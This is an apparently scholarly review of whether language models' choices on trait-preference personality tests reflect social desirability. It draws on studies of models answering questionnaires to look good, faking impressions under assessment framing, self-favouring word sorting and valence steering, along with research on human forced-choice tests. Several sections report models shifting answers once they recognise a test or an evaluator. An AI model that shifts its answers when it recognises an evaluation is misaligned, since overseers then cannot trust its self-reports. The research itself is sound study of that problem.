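After training on the "loving" constitution, the three small models' scores agreed more closely and spread out. A larger g could produce both effects. Suppose each model's scores have a common part, gs, and a part of their own that training doesn't change. If the models' own parts are unrelated, a correlation of 0.44 means the common part accounts for about 44% of the variance. To raise that share to 87%, g would have to grow roughly threefold, which would about double the standard deviation of the scores.

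However, the same calculation works for anything the models have in common. They all learned from one teacher, so they could share a loving disposition, a preference for favourable words or a mixture of the two. The common part could also come partly from the judge. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a small language model inferring people's personalities from their preferences recognised high levels of traits far better than low ones, which they attribute to social desirability.

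A single weight, g, can't account for the differences between the "loving" and "flourishing" personas. If the models differed only in g, the one with the larger g would score higher on every favourable word, including both "gentle" (likableness 5.03) and "ethical" (4.76). Instead, the "loving" model became gentler while the "flourishing" model moved more towards ethics. The two models must have learned something more specific, even if it was only which favourable words to prefer.

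General desirability explains even less well why all nine frontier models that Krishna and colleagues tested scored higher on Assistant traits than on Creative ones. Anderson's list, as reproduced by Wright, includes seven of the 15 Assistant words and nine of the 17 Creative words. Raters liked the Creative words slightly more, giving them an average likableness of 4.00, compared with 3.86 for the Assistant words. Without "sarcastic", the Creative average would be 4.23. "Adventurous" (4.41) is over a point more likable than "methodical" (3.25), yet "adventurous" had an average rank of only 110th out of 144 across the nine models.

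The differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 don't fit a rise in g either. "Conservative", which Anderson's raters found slightly unfavourable (2.95), ranks 61 places higher in GPT-5.1, while "enthusiastic" (4.89) ranks 47 places lower. A larger weight on general desirability would have moved both words the other way.

Role desirability could explain these results better. Adding a separately weighted term for it to the formula would allow "methodical" to rank near the top and "adventurous" near the bottom. But until someone collects ratings of how desirable each of the 144 words is in an AI assistant, this explanation is too flexible, because one could infer from any high-ranking trait that people must want it in an assistant.

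Krishna and colleagues report another pattern that a common weight would produce. Models with more widely spread scores tended to have lower Creative scores, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between Creative score and how tightly a model's scores clustered. If all nine models share roughly the same preferences for Assistant traits and differ mostly in how strong those preferences are, the models with stronger preferences will have more extreme scores and rank creative words lower.

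But that can't be the whole explanation. Krishna and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the differences among models. If the models differed only in one weight, one pattern should account for nearly all of the variation apart from noise, but the main pattern, shown as the main axis in their plot, accounts for 32.4%.

### The regression that nobody seems to have published

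No published study appears to have regressed trait-choice scores on desirability values. Yazan lists uncontrolled valence as a limitation of the study, because every quality had positive wording, but doesn't estimate the effect of valence.

Researchers could do much of this work without running any more models. Krishna and colleagues have released their code and all their data, including 102,560 replies from the nine models and GPT-4o. Britz and colleagues have published their ratings of 500 adjectives, and Anderson's list covers just over 50 of the 144 trait words. People would need to rate any trait words missing from the newer list, ideally along with the rest, so that the same raters score every word on the same scale.

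The analysis should use individual trials instead of Elo scores. A logistic regression would use the difference in desirability between the two traits, and the order in which they appeared, to predict which trait the judge named in each trial. It should also allow for some words being chosen more or less often than their desirability predicts. Otherwise, the regression would treat some 10,000 trials per model as independent evidence about desirability, when there are only 144 words. The small number of words limits precision. If desirability and trait scores correlated at 0.5 across the 144 words, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.61.

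A trait's visibility and the frequency of its name could also affect the choice, and Britz and colleagues provide data on both. They asked people how easily an observer can see each trait, and found that more desirable traits were somewhat easier to see (a correlation of 0.24). Since the judge has to infer the trait from a reply, it may choose visible traits more often regardless of their desirability. Desirable words are also slightly more common in English, and a model may choose familiar words more often. Including visibility and word frequency in the regression would separate their effects from that of desirability.

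The resulting slope would estimate bk + g, so a steep slope wouldn't prove that the models favour desirable words. But if dispositions tend to rise with desirability, the slope is an upper limit on g. A slope near zero would then support the test, because general desirability would have little influence on the ranking. A large g could produce a near-zero slope only if the models' dispositions tended to fall as desirability rose. The Assistant and Creative averages suggest that the slope for frontier models may be fairly small once obviously bad words, such as "foolish", are removed. Adding ratings of role desirability would show whether they account for more of the ranking.

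For the before-and-after comparisons, a researcher could rerun the test on the models that Maiya and colleagues released, which cover all eleven personas, and estimate a slope for each one before and after training. If the slope hardly changes, a shift in g probably didn't produce the new scores, unless a change in disposition happened to offset the shift. Repeating this with the prompt that tells the model to choose "randomly" would help identify the source of any slope. A model that was only trying to look good could follow that instruction, since a random choice wouldn't reflect badly on it, but a model with a learned association might still favour the nicer word.

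## Evidence that language models' answers follow desirability

Nobody has published that regression, but researchers have looked for effects of desirability in other tasks. Most used questionnaires in which the model rates statements about itself. Others had models sort good and bad words, or choose between options that differed only in how positive the model's internal state had been while it processed them. Many of these experiments also provide evidence on whether a model would favour desirable answers because of learned association, self-presentation or trained values.

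### Questionnaires that a model can recognise

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) report an influential early experiment. They gave models a 100-statement questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists measure most often. People generally consider it good to score high on four of these traits and low on the fifth, neuroticism, which covers worry and vulnerability to stress. The researchers varied the number of statements per prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new session for each batch. It is obvious that 20 statements together are part of a test, but much less so with a single statement.

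GPT-4's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed as follows:

| Trait | One statement per prompt | 20 statements per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. A shift that large would take an average person past about 88% of the population. The other models' scores moved the same way. As the number of statements per prompt rose from 1 to 10, scores shifted by 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

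Salecha and colleagues think the models were reacting to being evaluated. That would make the behavior what psychologists call socially desirable responding, which means answering to look good rather than to describe oneself accurately. Two further results support their view. Given five statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell with over 90% accuracy that they came from a personality survey. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its answers to single statements shifted about as much as they did when it saw five statements at once. Shuffling the statements, paraphrasing them and changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference.

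*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) used a similar design with four questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. Four OpenAI models answered as a random member of the public, given either one question at a time or the whole questionnaire. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the answers were significantly healthier with the whole questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's average depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. The longer prompt may have made the models more likely to recognise a test, but O'Malley points out that it could also have put them into a more formal clinical register, or pulled their answers towards the middle of the scale by mixing questions of different tone.

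A simpler explanation for many of these shifts is that the answers became more accurate. The models were supposed to be ordinary members of the public, who score about 3 on that depression questionnaire. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the whole questionnaire moved the average score closer to the published population average, though only barely in one case. These 15 include GPT-4o mini's drinking score, even though it moved in the undesirable direction, from 2.5 to 5.2, against a population average of 3.8. A model that recognises a questionnaire may recall how people usually answer it. This explanation is tentative because the population figures come from particular samples, and O'Malley uses them only for orientation.

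Accuracy is a weaker explanation for GPT-4's personality scores, because they went past the human average. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives human averages of 3.55 for conscientiousness, 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism, taken from a different Big Five questionnaire. With 20 statements per prompt, GPT-4 scored well beyond all three on the desirable side. The same paper reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69, 4.27 and 2.11 on these traits over 20 administrations, so the pattern is not confined to older models. GPT-5's extraversion was close to the human average, at 3.10 compared with 3.18. These scores come from one standard set-up, so they can't show whether a model is careful and considerate or only answers in a way that makes it appear so.

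### Making a good or bad impression

If self-presentation explains models' desirable answers, models should give less desirable ones when those would serve them better. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Dark Triad, three traits most people dislike: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism and psychopathy. It tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each trait, the models were given about 1,000 everyday situations and chose among four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it.

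In the baseline condition, the prompt said that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In the other conditions, it said that the model was undergoing a psychological assessment for a job or a court. One job was at a psychological treatment centre, where a kind and stable applicant would presumably do well. Another was a senior post restructuring an organisation, which involved decisions that would hurt employees. The prompts didn't specify what impression the models should make.

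Compared with baseline, most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic responses when applying to the treatment centre and more when applying for the restructuring job. The court scenarios had weaker and less consistent effects. Psychopathy results also varied more from model to model, partly because many models were already near the minimum at baseline.

This is better evidence of self-presentation than a shift towards desirable answers alone, because a fixed preference for whatever sounds good couldn't produce the increase. It also differs from the result in *GenPT*, where the setting made almost no difference. But the models might have been playing a character. Text about executives who cut jobs probably contains more ruthless behaviour than text about therapists, so learned association could produce the same results without the model trying to impress an assessor. A useful control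 would describe the same two jobs with no assessment, for example by telling the model that it already holds the post.

Popa and colleagues also told the models to make a bad impression. For the restructuring job, they told them to project a ruthless profile, and most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. GPT-4.1 often gave no valid answer, particularly in the court scenario. The usual low scores therefore don't come from an inability to identify or select the nastier response. But a model's response to an instruction to look ruthless is weak evidence of what it does without one, and the same applies to Okada and colleagues' instruction to make a good impression.

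### Agreement with statements

A high score on a questionnaire can also come from a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Psychologists guard against this with reverse-keyed statements, where agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it, so someone who agrees with both scores near the middle.

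Salecha and colleagues reworded their questionnaire to make all statements positively keyed, and then to make them all reverse-keyed. GPT-4's shift was 1.15 standard deviations in the first version and 0.54 in the second. On four of the five traits, agreeing more makes a model look better in the first version and worse in the second. If agreement adds as much to one shift as it subtracts from the other, the part due to desirability is their average, about 0.85 standard deviations, and agreement accounts for roughly a quarter of the shift in the positively keyed version. The desirability part could be larger, since the reverse-keyed statements used negations, which models sometimes misread.

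Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, seem at first to contradict this. They gave a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For each respondent, they averaged the answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed statements separately. On a five-point scale, their model of the two averages is:

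ordinary average = t + b

reverse-keyed average = 6 − t + b

Here t is the respondent's level of the trait, and b is a directional bias, a tendency to answer towards the high or low end of the scale regardless of content. If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with a high average on ordinary items will have a low average on reverse-keyed items, but if they differ mostly in bias, the two averages will rise and fall together. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models.

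Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so this bias isn't simple agreement. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 statements. The bias was weaker in more capable models but didn't disappear. It also affected tasks with no statements to agree with, such as choosing between two gambles, where a biased model may favour the option labelled B whichever gamble that is.

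Meyer and colleagues point out that the bias is also distinct from desirability. A model that gives the desirable answers about calmness will agree that it keeps its cool and deny that it worries, so both answers raise the estimated trait level, t. Suppose a model's disposition would put its agreeableness at 3.5 and desirability adds 0.7. With a bias of 0.3, its average is 4.5 on ordinary items and 2.1 on reverse-keyed items. The two equations recover the bias of 0.3 and a trait level of 4.2, but they can't separate the 3.5 from the 0.7, so removing the bias doesn't remove the effect of desirability.

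The figure of 81–90% also concerns only differences between models. If desirability raised every model's agreeableness by the same amount, it would not contribute to those differences, but it should show up in the models' average level. Meyer and colleagues have evidence against a strong shared effect, because the models' trait levels clustered near the middle of the scale. But their main analysis presented each statement in a fresh conversation, the condition in which GPT-4's answers were also closest to the middle. In addition, most of the 56 models were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and some were very small. The two studies are compatible if desirability has little effect on models' answers to isolated statements and more effect once they can see a whole test.

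A trait-choice test presents one pair at a time, but its prompt gives the model more context than an isolated statement would, because it describes the model and asks it to adopt a trait. A tendency to agree can't favour either trait, because the model has to reject one of them. A bias towards the first or second option can still affect individual choices, but random ordering keeps it from favouring desirable traits.

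### Agreement between models on which words are good

Desirability can push different models' rankings in the same direction only if the models agree on which words are good. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) measured this in *Machine individuality*. Ten open-weight models rated over 100,000 words on 14 properties, including valence, concreteness, humour and association with men or women. With five repetitions, this came to 74.9 million ratings.

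Kriegmair and Wulff divided the variation in these ratings into four parts: consensus, which depends only on the word; bias, a model's tendency to rate all words higher or lower than other models do; idiosyncrasy, its tendency to do so for particular words; and noise. Idiosyncrasy made up 16.9% of the variation on average and 34.0% for association with men or women, but only 4.8% for valence, where consensus dominated.

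So models differ from one another in stable ways in how they respond to words, but they mostly agree on which words are positive. This agreement makes it more plausible that a shared preference for favourable words helped produce the similar rankings that Krishna and colleagues obtained from nine companies' models. But a model can classify "wise" as positive without being more likely to adopt that trait. Models may also agree less about trait names, because a trait-choice test often pairs words that are much closer in valence than the obvious contrasts, such as "peace" and "war", that make agreement easy on a list of 100,000 words.

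### Good words and the model's own name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) studied whether models connect good words with themselves. They gave a model 16 words, half good ("wonderful", "peace") and half bad ("terrible", "war"), and told it to write one of two names after each, usually its own or a rival's. They measured the share of words placed in the model's favour, meaning good words with its own name and bad words with the rival's. Even-handed sorting would give 50%.

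On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o placed 98% of the words in its own favour against Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, the figure was 53%, which isn't significantly different from chance. The website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, but requests through the interface don't. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%. When the line identified it as Gemini, GPT-4o put nearly all the good words with Gemini, and only 0.2% of its placements favoured GPT.

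These percentages show which side a model favours but exaggerate how strongly. In the condition without an identity, the average was near 50%, but the published effect sizes imply that individual trials varied almost as widely as possible. In nearly every trial, GPT-4o must have given one name almost all the good words and the other almost all the bad ones, with the favoured name varying from trial to trial. The model apparently sorted the words into good and bad, and its identity determined which name got the good ones. Even a weak preference could produce 94% if it determined that choice in each trial.

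Lehr and colleagues found much smaller effects when they asked models for ratings in realistic situations. Models rated job applicants who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, as well as software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. The option connected with the model's assigned identity scored significantly higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, but often by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

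Learned association fits these results best. The preference followed whichever identity the prompt assigned, even "Kingo", a fictional model that GPT-4o and Gemini could have learned nothing about. Mentioning a name wasn't enough to produce the preference, since a prompt that began "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make GPT-4o favour GPT. With no identity assigned, both models still connected good words with pronouns such as "me" and "myself". Self-presentation is less likely, because calling a rival "terrible" would probably make a bad impression, especially after an instruction to be neutral. That instruction had no effect on Gemini and only a slight one on GPT-4o.

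If a model associates the word "me" with good words, an instruction to adopt a trait could favour the desirable one independently of the model's disposition. The trait-choice prompt addresses the model as "you" and instructs it to take on one of the words, so the model has to link itself to a word. This effect would add to any association between AI assistants and favourable descriptions. It would also fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. A researcher could test for it by having the model choose traits for both itself and a story character, then checking whether it favours desirable words less strongly for the character.

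### Valence and choice before and after post-training

The word-sorting task gives the model words that are recognizably good or bad. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether valence affects a model's choices when nothing in the text reveals it. They used steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it processes text. To find a pattern for valence, they compared the model's activity on passages about good states, such as contentment, and bad ones, such as dread.

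The model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. Berg and Kaiser steered it during the visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. They measured its preference as the log-odds of naming one zone over the other, the same quantity as in the formula for trait choices.

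Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely. In the first version of the experiment, steering also changed what the model wrote, which could have explained the effect. Under negative steering, for example, OLMo-2-32B described flickering lights and an oppressive silence, which most readers would find unpleasant. In a second version, Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all the descriptions without steering, and steered it only while it reread the passages about one zone. The visible text was identical in every condition, and only the intermediate results that the model stores as it reads differed. Choices still followed the valence of the steering, and did so more strongly when the steering was stronger.

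This effect was robust in all of the seven open-weight models except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it with the original question, so steering hadn't just made one zone's name more likely to appear. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

Self-presentation can't easily explain this preference, because choosing Zone K7 over Zone M2 doesn't make the model look better. The preference also didn't depend on the visits being the model's own. When the same kind of passages described visits by a person called Maya, steering them influenced the model's choice about as much. It also influenced which zone the model predicted a person who had visited neither would choose. The steering had apparently made the zone itself seem good or bad. In the word-sorting results, by contrast, the effect depended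 entirely on which name the model took to be its own.

Berg and Kaiser also traced the effect through the training of OLMo-2-32B, using versions released at several stages. The base model, which has learned only to continue text, hardly showed the effect. The effect grew somewhat after training on example replies, but most of the increase came with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The internal pattern for valence was nearly the same at every stage. This suggests that the base model could already represent good and bad, and that preference training taught it to choose accordingly.

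This suggests that a model learns how desirable words are from ordinary text and acquires much of its weight on desirability, g in the trait-choice formula, later. But the base model may just have been bad at answering the question, since its choices hardly depended on the visible descriptions either, even when one zone was clearly pleasant and the other frightening. A base model often continues a prompt instead of following it, so some of what emerged in training could be the ability to treat the question as a choice. The result also comes from a single family of models.

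Preference training could produce such a weight without giving the model good values. Rewarding honest and considerate replies might teach the model to value honesty and consideration, or it might teach the cruder rule of picking whichever option seems positive. The cruder rule is closer to learned association, even though it comes from the same stage of training as the values developers want. The zone experiment can't show which of the two a model learned, because the zones had no content for a value to apply to.

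Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, also compared models before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They gave eleven models and about 500 people per task short descriptions of fictional people, with details such as gender, religion and occupation varied at random. The respondents judged, for example, whether a wage was fair or how close they could imagine being to the person. Social scientists like this method because people judging a whole description are less aware that the researcher is studying their prejudices, and so have less reason to hide them.

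People expressed familiar prejudices, such as those against Muslims. Some models did the opposite, rating people from Syria well above people from Poland or Ukraine. The models also generally rated men lower than women on social closeness, by up to 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. These reversals were particularly strong in post-trained models, and stronger for gender and race, which developers often test. Weeber and colleagues suggest that naming a disadvantaged group triggers desirable behaviour learned in post-training. Base models often failed to give a usable answer, which makes their comparison with post-trained models less exact.

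This supports the view that trained values are one source of desirable answers, but those values may be narrow. Weeber and colleagues found that biases against the same groups persisted in tasks that measured them less openly, where a model that valued fairness in general should also have been fairer. The models seem to have learned only how to respond when certain words appear. A trait-choice prompt states the trait names outright, so a model could learn to choose "ethical" in the same narrow way.

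### From ratings and sorted words to adopted traits

None of these experiments had a model choose a trait and then act it out. In most of them, the model only gave a rating, picked a described response or put a name after a word. In a trait-choice trial, it also has to write a reply in the chosen manner. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, "methodical" is easier to act out than "compassionate", and the model may choose it for that reason even if "compassionate" is the more desirable word. A preference for a favourable word can affect the ranking only if it shows in the reply. Questionnaire answers are a poor guide to whether it will, since models' self-reports often don't match what they do.

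The effect sizes can't be converted into a value of g for the trait-choice formula either. GPT-4's shift of 1.20 standard deviations measures how much its ratings changed between two prompts, and the 94% in the word-sorting task probably reflects a tie-breaker. Desirability in these experiments also meant desirability in a person or the plain goodness of a word, and none of them measured role desirability.

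Researchers could apply the same manipulations to the trait-choice test. To look for self-presentation, they could tell the model that the choice is part of a personality assessment, as Salecha and colleagues did with their questionnaire, and see whether it chooses the more desirable trait more often. To look for learned association, they could remove the sentence that identifies the model as an AI assistant, or replace it with a different identity. They could also use the released versions of OLMo-2-32B to estimate the weight on desirability after each stage of training. They would first need to check that each version can adopt a trait when given only one, because the early versions may fail at the task for reasons unrelated to desirability.

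## How human personality tests limit faking with forced choices

Most of the questionnaires on which language models gave socially desirable answers asked for ratings. Psychologists had seen the same problem much earlier in people, especially job applicants, who have something to gain by looking good. One remedy, dating from the 1940s, is forced choice, in which respondents choose between statements or rank them instead of rating each one alone. A trait-choice test is also a forced choice, so research on human tests helps show how far the format protects against socially desirable answers.

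### Choices instead of ratings

Suppose an employer asks applicants how well "I am diligent" and "I am friendly" describe them, on a scale from 1 to 5. An applicant who wants the job can give both statements a 5. If the employer instead asks which statement describes the applicant better, the applicant can choose only one. When both qualities would impress the employer equally, neither answer has an advantage, so the applicant may as well tell the truth. Some might pick at random instead, but that adds noise to the scores without raising them all.

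Many tests present statements in blocks of three or four and ask respondents which statement is most like them and which is least. A full ranking of three statements gives the results of three pairwise comparisons, and a full ranking of four gives six.

Forced choice completely removes distortions that affect all statements equally. Brown explains in *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice* that nobody can agree with every statement or rate everything highly when preferring one statement means rejecting another. The format therefore removes, for example, the general leaning towards one end of the scale that Meyer and colleagues found in language models.

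But desirability makes some statements more attractive, such as "I am diligent", and others less so, such as "I often arrive late". In the formula for trait choices, its effect is g(sA − sB), where g is the weight on desirability and sA and sB are the desirability values of the two statements. Forcing a choice doesn't remove this term, which disappears only if the two values are equal. Most of the protection against faking therefore has to come from matching the statements on desirability.

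### The first well-known test with matched pairs

Allen Edwards, who had found that people more often claim traits that others rate as desirable, used matching in the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule. The revised version, published in 1959, has 225 items covering 15 personality variables, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Edwards Personal Preference Schedule (revised)*. The statements concern likes and feelings, such as "I like to do new and different things".

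Each item is a pair of statements that have similar desirability values but concern different variables, and the respondent picks the one that fits them better. Every variable is paired with each of the other 14 twice, which makes 210 pairs, and 15 of these pairs are repeated to check that the respondent answers consistently.

The matching worked to some extent. In *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule*, Stricker (1963) reviewed a decade of research and concluded that the test had reduced the influence of social desirability, but found little justification for assuming that its scales measure what they are supposed to measure.

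The paired statements were also less closely matched than their ratings suggested. Edwards's raters had judged one statement at a time, but respondents read two together. By about 1960, psychologists had found that people who saw both statements could still consider one more desirable, even when the two had been rated equally on their own. Brown cites a 1960 paper by Feldman and Corah as early evidence against the format.

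Raters might give both "I keep my promises" and "I keep my desk tidy" a high score when rating them separately, but see keeping promises as much more important when the two are side by side. In *Mixed-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend a second round of ratings in which raters see all the statements in a block together. The test developer should then rebuild any block in which the ratings are too far apart.

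### Simple counts compare traits within one person

The obvious way to score a forced-choice test is to give a point to the trait behind each chosen statement. In the Edwards schedule, every respondent then has 210 points in total, leaving out the repeated pairs, so someone who scores high on some traits has to score low on others. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, from the Latin for "self", because they describe each trait relative to the person's other traits.

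Brown illustrates the problem with two people who each divide 100 points among four statements. Person X gives 50 points to "I catch on to things quickly", which measures openness, and 10 to "I have a good word for everyone", which measures agreeableness. Person Y gives them 10 and 60. X has the higher openness score, but Y may still catch on faster than X and have given that statement fewer points because Y is even more agreeable. The scores show that openness ranks high among X's traits and low among Y's, but they don't show which person is more open.

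Because ipsative scores add up to a fixed total, they correlate negatively on average, even when the underlying traits tend to occur together. Their correlations with any outside measure must also cancel out. If the conscientiousness score predicts good work, some other score must appear to predict bad work, even if that trait does no harm.

Elo scores from a trait-choice test have the same limitation, because they average 1,000 for every model. If "ethical" scores 1,200 in Claude and 1,100 in GPT, for example, it ranks higher among Claude's preferences than among GPT's, but Claude isn't necessarily the more ethical model.

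### The Thurstonian model

Psychologists can get around this with a Thurstonian item response model, which infers trait levels from choices by giving each statement a hidden utility. The idea goes back to Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people compare two things by how much each is worth to them at that moment. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares turned it into a scoring method for forced-choice tests in 2011. In Brown's account, the utility of a statement to a respondent is:

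utility = average appeal + loading × trait level + random error

The loading is the strength of the connection between the trait and the statement. "I pay attention to details" has a positive loading on conscientiousness, because conscientious people find it more fitting. "I miss important details" has a negative one. The respondent chooses the statement with the higher utility, so the probability of preferring statement A to statement B is:

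P(A over B) = Φ[(mA − mB + LA·tA − LB·tB) / √(vA + vB)]

Here m is a statement's average appeal, L is its loading, t is the respondent's level of the trait that the statement measures, and v is the variance of the random error. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. A computer estimates the appeals and loadings from many people's answers and then finds the trait levels that best explain each person's choices.

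This is close to the formula for trait choices, except that m now includes general desirability. Unlike the Elo method, this model therefore adjusts for differences in appeal. If almost everyone prefers A to B, the model estimates a large difference in appeal, and picking A raises a respondent's estimated trait score only slightly.

The correction works only when respondents share the same preference for desirable statements. If one applicant favours these statements more than others do, or starts doing so when a job is at stake, the extra preference still looks like a higher trait level.

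The model can also recover trait levels that are comparable across people only if the test includes suitable pairs. Suppose A and B measure different traits and are equally appealing, and each has a loading of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.36. Someone whose trait levels are 1 and 0 chooses A 83% of the time. Someone with levels of 2 and 1 has more of both traits but also chooses A 83% of the time, because the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two levels.

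If B's loading is −0.8 instead, the person with levels of 1 and 0 still chooses A 83% of the time, but the person with levels of 2 and 1 now chooses it 99.8% of the time. This pair is mixed-keyed, meaning that one statement indicates a higher level of its trait and the other indicates a lower level. Mixed-keyed pairs measure a person's combined level on the two traits, which pairs keyed in the same direction barely do.

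Statements that indicate a low level of a good trait usually describe something bad. "I am hardworking" and "I often come to work late" are keyed in opposite directions, but any applicant could see which is the better answer. The pairs that help most with scoring therefore tend to be the easiest to fake.

Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, found evidence of this conflict in 49 samples of people who had taken matching tests in both formats. Forced-choice scores were more ipsative when the statements within each block were equally desirable. Item response scoring reduced the problem compared with simple counts, but eliminated it only when some blocks were unbalanced. The more ipsative tests resisted faking better but were less valid measures of the traits.

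### How much faking remains

To measure how much people can distort their test scores, researchers usually compare honest answers with answers given under a fake-good instruction, which tells people to make the best possible impression. They express the rise in average scores in standard deviations.

*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) is the fairest comparison of choices with ratings. This meta-analysis pooled results only from earlier studies with matched versions of a test in the two formats, so differences between tests or situations were less likely to be mistaken for differences between formats.

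| Traits | Rise with choices | Rise with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Traits desirable in the context | 0.61 | 0.99 |

On the traits that matter most to someone trying to look good, faking would move an average person above about 73% of honest respondents on a forced-choice test and 84% on a rating-scale test. Forced choice removed a little under 40% of the distortion, which is worthwhile, but most of it remains. Scores from the two formats predicted outside outcomes about equally well overall, but forced-choice scores predicted them better when people were faking.

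Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, reported a much smaller figure. They compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, including real and simulated job applications, and found that scores were only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall when the stakes were high. Tests with statements balanced in desirability resisted faking better, which supports matching.

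The figure of 0.06 probably overstates how well the format limits faking. In a forced-choice test, claiming more of one trait usually means claiming less of another. If scores are simple counts of the choices made, the changes across all the scales add up to zero, however much people fake. A small average can therefore hide large shifts in particular traits, and Cao and Drasgow found more inflation on traits relevant to the job than on others.

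Their largest source of data was a single study of more than 120,000 people who took the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System, a test used by the US military. The low-stakes group took it alongside tests that counted towards real selection, and nobody had told them that this one was only for research. If they were also trying to look good, comparing them with the high-stakes group would miss much of the faking.

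A later meta-analysis of 82 samples examined each of the five main personality traits separately, and separated experiments from real job applications. Conscientiousness, which almost every employer wants, was the easiest trait to inflate. People scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on it when told to fake a good impression than when told to answer honestly. Real applicants scored 0.35 higher on it than comparison groups, while their scores on the other four traits ranged from 0.21 lower to 0.05 higher. This pattern would be expected if applicants gave up other good qualities to appear conscientious, but people who apply for jobs may also differ from those who don't.

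### Agreement on the ideal answer

To fake a choice, people need some idea of which answer looks best. Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), in *Spotting the "ideal" personality response*, measured how strongly 436 respondents agreed on the answer an ideal applicant would give. They varied how closely the statements in each block matched and which job the applicant wanted.

Respondents agreed only slightly on the ideal answer when the matching was closest, and agreed noticeably more as the matching became poorer. This is more direct evidence for matching than a small rise in scores, because it shows that close matching removes most of the agreement about which answer a faker should choose.

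Individual scores can be wrong even when faking barely changes the average. When fakers disagree about the ideal answer, their distortions go in different directions and largely cancel out. Researchers should therefore also check whether people rank in the same order when they fake as when they answer honestly. After correcting for measurement error, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between honest and faked scores on their best-matched forced-choice test, compared with 0.72 for ratings.

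The ideal answer also depended on the job, even in closely matched blocks. Two statements can be equally attractive in one job but not in another, much as Diers found that pairs matched for American students were unequal for Hungarians. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that a test for a particular job use desirability ratings specific to that job.

For an AI assistant, this means pairing traits that are equally desirable in an assistant. "Methodical" and "excitable" would be an excellent match by Anderson's ratings of people, but a poor one if people want assistants to be methodical and not excitable.

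### Matching and mixed keying in one experiment

Li and colleagues tested how far a forced-choice test can combine good matching with good scoring. They arranged the same 60 statements into four forced-choice tests, each with 20 blocks of three. The statements came from a questionnaire on six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The tests differed in how closely the statements in a block matched in desirability and in how many blocks had mixed keys.

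About 2,150 people answered honestly, each taking one of the four tests and then rating all 60 statements. Three months later, 1,177 of them returned. The researchers asked them to name their dream job, explain why they wanted it, and imagine that a personality test would decide who got a final interview. They then took the same forced-choice test and rated the statements again.

| Average largest gap within a block (1–5 scale) | Blocks with mixed keys | Rise in scores when faking | Correlation with ratings when honest |
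|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 3 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.37 | 6 of 20 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 0.86 | 13 of 20 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 1.09 | 12 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

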